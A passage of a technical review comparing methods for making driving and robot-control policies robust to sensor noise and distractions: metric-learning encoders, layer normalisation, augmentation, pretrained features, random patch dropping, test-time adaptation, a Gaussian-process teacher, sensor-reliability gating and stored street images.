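Most of these papers introduce a new method and compare it with older ones on tasks that the new method's developers chose. Luo and colleagues instead tested seven existing methods. Five of them (DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR) train an encoder with a metric loss, which makes distances between latent states match differences in reward and future behaviour. DBC-normed is a version of DBC with bounded latent vectors. The other two methods, SAC and DeepMDP, have no metric loss.

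The tasks again come from the DeepMind Control Suite, and none involves driving. Some give the policy images. Others give it measurements of the robot's state, such as joint angles, along with random numbers that it should ignore. A configuration is one task with one kind of noise:

| Input and noise | Tasks | Noise settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements with random numbers added | 20 | 10 | 200 |
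| Measurements mixed with random numbers | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Images, same backgrounds in training and test | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Images, new backgrounds in the test | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Total | | | 370 |

In the second row, every input number is a weighted sum of measurements and noise, so the encoder can't simply discard some inputs. The researchers trained each method 12 times per configuration on measurements and five times on images, far more than in the driving tests.

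SimSR did best on most measurement tasks and RAP on most image tasks. DBC was consistently the worst. SAC and DeepMDP did well, although earlier papers had often overlooked them.

RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning. Luo and colleagues used the settings in RAP's public code, which multiply one part of the distance by 0.000001, and they note that this almost disables metric learning. RAP also had a longer latent vector and lower learning rates than the other methods, and either could have contributed to its success.

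### Normalisation and next-state prediction

Luo and colleagues then looked for why SimSR led. SimSR rescales every latent vector to the same length, which most of the other methods didn't do in the measurement tasks. The researchers therefore added layer normalisation, which gives the numbers in each latent vector a fixed average and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The table shows the published scores averaged over six tasks with measurements as input.

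| Method | Metric loss | Next-state loss | Score without layer normalisation | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP more than doubled its score and matched SimSR without using a metric loss. Its score rose from 168 to 926 on one of the harder tasks, turning an object with a robot finger. Layer normalisation did not improve SimSR, presumably because SimSR already normalised its latent vectors.

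DeepMDP and DBC both learn to predict the reward and the next latent state, but DBC adds a metric loss. DBC scored lower than DeepMDP with and without layer normalisation, so the metric loss seems to have lowered performance in these tasks.

SimSR also depended on the next-state loss, which the paper calls self-prediction, and its performance fell sharply without it. In the image tasks, the encoders already had normalisation, and removing it substantially reduced every method's performance.

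### Testing the metric loss on its own

Scores can't separate the effect of a metric loss from everything else that trains the encoder. The denoising factor doesn't isolate the encoder's quality either, because it depends on which situations the policy encounters. A policy that keeps returning to similar positions under changing noise can make its encoder look better than it is.

To avoid both problems, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder alongside the one the policy used. The second encoder learned only from the loss under test, and the policy never received its output. The same kind of SAC policy collected the data in every case. For each image or set of measurements, they sampled 16 versions with the same robot state but different noise, as well as 16 random situations. They then calculated the denoising factor.

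Encoders trained only with a metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only with the next-state loss. Combining the two losses generally did no better than the next-state loss alone. Layer normalisation greatly improved the next-state encoder and helped the metric encoders only a little.

MICo had a low denoising factor because of how it defines distance. It compares two possible futures drawn independently, so two situations with the same robot state can have a distance above zero. Training then pushes their latent states apart even if only the noise differs.

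This experiment is good evidence that a metric loss adds little filtering in these robot tasks. It doesn't show how the second encoder would have affected control, because no policy used it. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order on the highway, where DBC drove 72 metres further than DeepMDP. Metric losses may be more useful in driving, or three training runs and DBC's own settings may have produced a misleading result.

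### Easy and hard distractions

Much of the earlier work on metric learning used greyscale video as the distraction. Luo and colleagues found that greyscale video was hardly more difficult than a plain background, even for SAC and DeepMDP. One likely reason is that the robot is coloured, so an encoder can find it by colour alone. Colour video caused a larger drop in performance when the test videos were new.

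Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest of the six image settings. This is surprising because predicting the next latent state should encourage an encoder to drop random noise. Luo and colleagues leave the cause for further study.

With measurements as input, adding more random numbers or making them larger reduced performance only moderately. Mixing the random numbers into the measurements caused a large drop in performance as the noise got stronger, even with layer normalisation, though DeepMDP and SimSR held up relatively well.

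Greyscale video is therefore an easy test for a filter. The relative difficulty of the highway test is hard to judge, because its clouds and shadows are in colour but change slowly.

### Filters that split or reshape the latent state

Other methods divide the latent state into relevant and irrelevant parts, or change what it stores. Fu and colleagues tested Task Informed Abstractions on simulated robots and video games, Wang and colleagues tested Denoised MDPs on simulated robots, and Zhu and colleagues tested RePo on robots. Policy-shaped prediction (2024), which trains a world model to reproduce mainly the parts of the image that influence the policy's actions, was tested on simulated robots. None of these four methods was tested on driving.

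Iso-Dream was tested on driving in CARLA. Its world model forecasts changes the car can't control, such as the movements of other cars, so that the policy can prepare for them. A good driving result may therefore come from better traffic forecasts rather than from removing distractions.

### Do newer driving models report perturbation tests?

Perturbation tests don't feature prominently in recent work on latent world models for driving. Zeng and Dong compare 14 systems that plan or learn to drive in a latent space. Their table lists the form of each system's latent state, the network that predicts future states, the main idea, and the inputs and outputs, but it has no column for robustness results. Only SEM2's description mentions robustness. Some of the others may include such tests, since a one-line description leaves out most experiments.

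Elsewhere in the same table, one system's description includes perturbing the latent state to help people interpret the network. This is different from testing the network with a degraded camera image.

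## How do augmentation, pretrained features and other methods compare with filtering?

Training on perturbed images has the best real-road evidence. In tests with glare, mud, raindrops and wet ground, a car completed all 12 drives after such training and only one of 12 before it. In simulation, features from large pretrained image networks raised success rates in unfamiliar conditions by about 30 percentage points. Neither set of tests included a latent filter, so it is unclear whether one would do better or worse.

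### Training on perturbed images

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training data. The two-channel example suggests why this could work without a filter. If the training data contain the noise, ordinary training reduces the weight on the noisy channel.

Lambertenghi and colleagues copied each training image once, applied a randomly chosen perturbation and severity level to the copy, and kept the original steering command as its label. They fine-tuned their steering network on the originals and copies together. On the road, they alternated between the two networks so that both drove in similar light and past similar parked cars.

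| Condition | Drives completed, original | Drives completed, fine-tuned | Cross-track error, original (m) | Cross-track error, fine-tuned (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 | 1.34 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 | 1.12 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 | 1.47 |

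In the four bad conditions, the cross-track errors cover only the part of the route that both networks completed. The original network did worst in glare, where it twice hit something about 14% of the way along the route.

Luck on individual drives can't explain this difference. If the two networks were equally good and the drives independent, a result this favourable to the fine-tuned network would occur about once in 200,000 experiments. But the experiment included only one network of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the fine-tuning were repeated.

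The fine-tuned network also had more training, and it drove slightly better in normal conditions. A third network with the same amount of extra training on clean images would show how much of the gain came from the perturbations, but extra clean training seems unlikely to account for 11 more completed drives. The researchers also trained and tested on the same street, which is a more serious limitation.

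The altered copies included synthetic glare, raindrops and splatter, so the network had trained on conditions similar to most of these tests, though nothing close to wet ground. Since half the images were altered and there were about 41 perturbations, each appeared in only about 1.2% of the training images. In the two-channel example, noise in 1% of the examples still left a weight of 0.33 on the noisy channel. The road result is better than this example would suggest, perhaps because the perturbations share some effects, so training on one also helps against others.

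Augmentation roughly doubled the training data but adds no computation during driving. Unlike the adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues tested, it didn't reduce the network's accuracy on clean images.

### Frozen pretrained features

A policy trained from scratch on a few recorded drives has to learn what roads look like from those drives alone. Mallak and Maalouf instead passed each camera image through a large network already trained on other images. They kept that network's parameters fixed and trained only a small vision transformer to turn its features into driving commands.

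The table compares three pretrained networks with the same transformer trained directly on images. DINO learned from images without labels, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and BLIP-2 connects an image network to a language model.

| Features | Mean success in unfamiliar environments (%) | Success after three changes (%) | Time per frame (ms) | Distance travelled in that time at 20 km/h (m) |
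|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 49.4 | 17 | 0.1 |
| DINO | 84.0 | 85.3 | about 40 | 0.2 |
| CLIP | 86.4 | 89.2 | about 67 | 0.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 2,355 | 13.1 |

DINO achieved 86% of BLIP-2's improvement with less than 2% of the computing time. BLIP-2 is far too slow for a moving car, and even DINO takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between camera frames, so a car with similar hardware would have to skip some frames. If the simulator waits for each command, the success rates don't reflect these delays.

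More driving data helped much less. Going from 5 to 14 recorded summer drives raised the success rate of the transformer without pretrained features from 52.4% to 57.2%. The paper attributes a gain of 11.8 points to more data, but that figure compares 5 spring drives with 14 summer drives, so it includes the effect of the season.

The variety of training data could matter more than the quantity. When Mallak and Maalouf added night drives on country roads to the BLIP-2 policy's training data, its success rate on dry city streets by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. Its success rate in the original environment fell slightly, from 100% to 98.3%.

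The pretrained networks had almost certainly processed many images of snow, darkness and cities, so these conditions were new only to the small transformer. Pretraining differs from filtering because DINO's features represent billboards and buildings as well as lanes, and its training doesn't teach it which of these are irrelevant to driving. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of pretraining from the benefit of a much larger network.

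### Discarding features at random

If a policy improves when a filter removes part of its latent state, the filter may have removed the right part, or removing almost any part might have helped. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to tell these explanations apart, because its method discards features without regard to their relevance.

The researchers started from Drive Anywhere, an earlier policy that uses BLIP-2 features for each of 256 image patches. BLIP-2 relates every patch to every other, so each patch's features also contain information about the rest of the scene. They confirmed this overlap with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the features vary. Of 64 directions, 17 accounted for 90% of the variance.

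For each frame, their method keeps a random half of the patches and sets the features of the rest to zero. In 14 unfamiliar environments in VISTA, the average share of an episode that the car drove without failure rose from 84.2% to 90.4%. The gain was larger in the city (74.0% to 83.8%) than on country roads (91.9% to 95.3%).

The 90.4% is the best result of nine versions, which differed in how many patches they kept and how they removed the others. Eight of the nine beat Drive Anywhere. The average of all nine was 87.7%, a gain of 3.5 points, which is a fairer estimate of the effect. The method also helped with DINO features, improving results in six of seven difficult environments and leaving one unchanged.

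Suppose random selection gives the policy in the two-channel example only one channel at a time. Both weights must then be 1, because each channel has to provide the answer by itself. When noise n with a variance of 1 appears in channel 2, the estimate is exact half the time and wrong by n the other half.

| How the policy uses the channels | Average squared error when noise appears |
|---|---|
| Channel 2 only | 1 |
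| One channel at random | 0.5 |
| Both channels equally | 0.25 |
| Channel 1 only, like an ideal filter | 0 |

Random selection prevents the policy from relying entirely on one bad feature, but it doesn't identify which feature is bad, so a learned filter could still do better. To show that it does, researchers would need to compare it with a version that discards the same share of features at random, which the SEM2 study does not do.

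Random selection could hide a small object. If most of the information about a distant pedestrian is in one patch, the chance that this patch is missing from five frames in a row (a sixth of a second) is 1 in 32. The overlap between patches reduces this risk.

The method also cuts computing time from 2.19 to 1.13 seconds per frame, which is still slow. This is a speedup of 1.9 times, although the paper gives 2.4. Mallak and colleagues used the policy to drive a Lexus in a park and an underground garage, where it avoided cones and boxes, but they report no success rate for these drives. Choosing patches by their content would be closer to a latent filter, but they leave that to future work.

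### Adapting while driving

Augmentation prepares a policy before it drives. Test-time adaptation changes the policy's parameters during the drive, without knowing the correct path. P²-TTA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, does this by reducing a loss with two parts:

loss = average entropy of the detections + ‖predicted position − observed position‖²

Entropy measures the uncertainty in the network's output. A detection with a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20. The second part compares the car's current position with the position the planner predicted from the previous frame.

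The method changes only scale and offset parameters in some of the network's normalisation layers. These make up 0.11% of all parameters according to the paper's text, but about 0.01% according to its own parameter counts. To limit the damage from a bad update, the method keeps the parameters close to a moving average of their recent values and cancels any update that doesn't improve the prediction of the car's current position.

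Fang and colleagues measure the share of the loss in performance that adaptation recovers:

recovery = (corrupted − adapted) / (corrupted − clean)

Severe noise raised UniAD's path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25, removing about 30% of the added error. Across six planners, adaptation removed an average of 36.4% of the increase in path error and 30.0% of the increase in collision rate. CoIRL-AD inflates the path-error average because noise added only 2 centimetres to its error and adaptation removed 94.8% of that. The average for the other five planners was 24.7%.

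Without the check on each update, which is one of the two safeguards, UniAD's collision rate was slightly higher than with no adaptation. With both safeguards and only the position part of the loss, UniAD's path error improved but its collision rate got worse.

A detection can have low entropy and still be wrong. When Delcore simulated failed cameras, UniAD detected no objects. If the network is confident that the road is empty, the entropy of its predictions is already low, so the entropy term in the loss does little to change them.

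The recorded drives also give the method information that a self-driving car wouldn't have. A human drove the car in these recordings, so comparing the plan with the car's observed position measures, a moment late, how far the plan was from where a competent driver went. When the planner controls the car, the car goes roughly where the planner intended. If noise makes the planner steer towards the verge, the car ends up near the verge as predicted, and the position part of the loss has little to correct.

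Closed-loop results are therefore more informative. Fang and colleagues tested five policies on ten Bench2Drive routes each, with severe noise.

| Policy | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noisy | Driving score, adapted | Successful routes, clean / noisy / adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 2 / 2 / 3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 6 / 1 / 1 |
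| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 4 / 2 / 2 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 7 / 4 / 6 |

Adaptation raised the average driving score from 50.0 to 55.7, closing about 27% of the gap to the clean score of 71.0. It added only three successful routes out of 50. When the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, so the true gain is probably smaller.

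Adaptation took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, and 47 milliseconds for UniAD. It also needs a good estimate of the car's position. With position errors of about 4 metres, heading errors of about 10 degrees and motion blur, adaptation did not reduce UniAD's path error, though it still improved the collision rate.

### Comparing new scenes with stored examples

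Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, use a library of driving situations to make a planner more robust. The library contains 7,168 learned latent vectors, each paired with a path from human driving. For a new scene, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples, combines the paths of the most similar vectors:

path = average path of the group + k(z, B) · K⁻¹ · W

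Here z is the part of the latent state that describes the car or another road user, B the stored vectors in the matching group, k their similarities to z, K their similarities to one another, and W their paths minus the group's average path. The method also estimates the prediction's uncertainty.

This resembles a latent filter in that a scene affects the path only through its similarity to known scenes. But if fog shifts z in a direction in which the stored vectors don't vary, all the similarities shrink by the same factor. If they halve, the path moves halfway towards the group's average and the uncertainty rises. An ideal filter would instead remove the shift and return the original path.

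Yasarla and colleagues mainly use the Gaussian process as a teacher. During training, the planner learns to match its predictions, and the car doesn't need the library afterwards. The teacher can also supply approximate paths for images from a new city or new conditions that have no recorded path. The table gives path error in metres and collision rate in per cent for the planner SparseDrive on degraded nuScenes images.

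| Training | Low light | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clean images | 0.577 / 0.145 | 0.729 / 0.369 |
| RoCA on clean images | 0.564 / 0.129 | 0.671 / 0.208 |
| RoCA, then degraded images without true paths | 0.531 / 0.098 | 0.589 / 0.146 |
| Ordinary training, then degraded images with true paths | 0.547 / 0.228 | 0.573 / 0.118 |
| RoCA, then degraded images with true paths | 0.526 / 0.090 | 0.541 / 0.104 |

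Under motion blur, ordinary training on blurred images achieved 83% of the best version's reduction in path error. RoCA's main advantage is that it reduced the error nearly as much without the true paths. In low light, the collision rates of 0.145% and 0.098% correspond to roughly nine and six frames in a validation set of about 6,000, which are too few to compare with confidence.

The table also doesn't show how much darkness harmed the planner. Elsewhere, the paper reports that SparseDrive's path error on unaltered images is 0.65 metres, which is higher than its error in low light, so the two tests probably used different settings.

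RoCA also improved transfer between cities. A small version of VAD trained in Boston had a collision rate of 0.430% in Singapore. RoCA reduced this to 0.211% without any images from Singapore and to 0.192% with unlabelled ones.

### Weighting sensors by reliability

A reliable part of an image is one that the sensor has recorded well. A relevant part is one that matters for driving. The two are independent:

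| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | A clear lane marking | A clear billboard |
| Unreliable | A lane marking behind mud on the lens | A billboard behind mud on the lens |

A latent filter is supposed to keep information that is relevant to driving, while a reliability filter keeps information that the camera has captured reliably. A reliability filter would therefore let through a clearly visible billboard, even though it is irrelevant to driving, but could stop the policy from trusting a false lane edge created by mud on the lens.

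Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, built such a reliability filter, VG-SAF, for a car with a camera and a lidar. During training, software damages part of the sensor data and records the damage M at each point, from 0 for none to 1 for total. A network learns to predict an uncertainty V that rises with the damage:

V_target = V_clean · exp(αM)

For most outputs, α is 3, so a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times the uncertainty of a clean one. A gate then multiplies the features at each point by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number. A second weight adjusts the balance between the two sensors, but neither sensor's share can fall below 15%.

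The comparison used 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The table gives the driving score and its standard deviation over three runs. TransFuser combines data from the two sensors without estimating their reliability.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | VG-SAF | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Lidar | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 1.7 |
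| Both | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 | 2.6 |

VG-SAF led in all three cases, but none of the leads is statistically significant, though the last comes close. With three runs of each method, a difference needs to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant. The comparison has no scores for undamaged sensors, so part of the lead may reflect better driving in general. Tao and colleagues gave all the methods the same training data, but it is unclear from the main text whether the other methods also trained on damaged images. If they didn't, augmentation could explain some of the lead.

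The researchers also switched the gates off in the trained network. With both sensors half damaged, the path error was about 1.3 metres with the gates off and 0.3 metres with them all on. This comparison probably overstates the gates' value. On clean data, the gates multiply the camera features by about 0.50 and the lidar features by about 0.25, so removing them makes the features two to four times as large as those the rest of the network was trained on. Training a separate network without gates would be a fairer test.

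A reliability filter needs at least one reliable input. When both sensors were damaged, VG-SAF reduced the lidar's weight but increased the camera's. It also reacted very little to shifted colours. For severe damage, it outputs an uncertainty for the whole path, which a safety system could use to slow the car.

VG-SAF takes 34 milliseconds per frame. It learns from labels for objects, depth and road areas, which the simulator supplies.

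### Stored views of the road ahead

When snow covers a stop sign, no filter can recover the sign from the camera image, but a picture taken on another day can show it. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives a planner Google Street View images of its route, stored as feature vectors at intervals of 5 metres. The planner receives 20 of these vectors at a time, covering about the next 100 metres.

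This adds information to the latent state, whereas a latent filter removes it:

new state = state + gate × information from memory

A small network sets the gate to a value between 0 and 1 by comparing the current state with what the memory supplies. The memory also includes a fixed set of learned vectors, which the planner can use instead when the stored pictures are wrong or out of date.

Yeon and colleagues added the module to four planners and tested them on a difficult subset of NAVSIM v2. The test's second stage uses synthetic images of altered situations. Higher collision, progress and total scores are better.

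| Planner | Total score | Avoiding collisions, second stage | Progress, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.7 → 32.4 | 79.4 → 78.8 | 86.6 → 85.2 |
| GTRS-DP | 26.3 → 30.1 | 81.3 → 83.9 | 83.2 → 82.3 |
| GTRS-Dense | 44.9 → 48.6 | 91.2 → 89.5 | 68.8 → 77.1 |
| DrivoR | 48.9 → 49.6 | 91.8 → 87.2 | 59.0 → 70.5 |

All four planners scored higher overall and stayed on the road more often, but three were slightly or clearly worse at avoiding collisions in the second stage. DrivoR and GTRS-Dense also made much more progress in that stage. They may have driven more aggressively because Street View gave them better information about the road ahead, although it couldn't show them where pedestrians were.

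The paper also reports that the stored views make planners more robust to corrupted sensor data. This is plausible for permanent features such as lanes and signs, as long as the car's location is known.

The memory takes up 939 megabytes for about 6.5 square kilometres, or roughly 14 gigabytes per 100 square kilometres. The planner also needs a map of how the lanes connect.

### The remedies side by side

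The last row describes SEM2's filter, for comparison.

| Remedy | What developers need in advance | Extra labels | Run-time cost | Type of test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on perturbed images | A list of likely perturbations | None | None | Real car on one street | May not help against a new kind of perturbation |
| Frozen pretrained features | A pretrained image network | None | 2.4 to 140 times the computing time | Closed loop in VISTA | Slow |
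| Random patch selection | A pretrained image network | None | About half that of using every patch, but still over a second | Closed loop in VISTA, some real driving | Doesn't identify irrelevant features |
| P²-TTA | Nothing about the perturbation | None | 8 to 47 ms per frame | Mostly recorded drives, ten closed-loop routes | Can't tell whether a confident detection is wrong |
| RoCA | Images from the new conditions, if it is to adapt | None | None if used only in training | Recorded drives | Few collisions to compare |
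| VG-SAF | A list of likely sensor faults | Objects, depth and road areas | 34 ms per frame in total | Closed loop in CARLA | Needs a second, working sensor |
| PriorEye | Street images, a lane map and the route | None | A small extra network and the stored images | Short simulated paths | Can't show anything temporary |
| Map-predicting filter | A decision about what belongs on the map | True maps | Two extra layers | Closed loop in CARLA | The gain may be due to chance or the lidar |

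None of the seven papers on the other remedies compares its method with a latent filter. The improvements can't be ranked across papers either, because the policies, perturbations and measures differ.

The closest comparisons come from research on filters. In Kim and colleagues' robot tests, their filter, SPD, outscored SODA and DrQ, which rely on altered training images. But SPD also uses altered images, and the background videos in the tests never covered the robot. The result is therefore little evidence of whether filtering helps a car in fog once its policy has trained on foggy images.

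Developers can combine augmentation with a latent filter by training the filter on perturbed images, since augmentation changes the training data and the filter changes the network. A filter can keep noise that was absent in training, which this would also address. To measure what each method contributes, researchers could train the same policy with augmentation, with a filter, with both and with neither, then test all four versions on a kind of perturbation left out of training.
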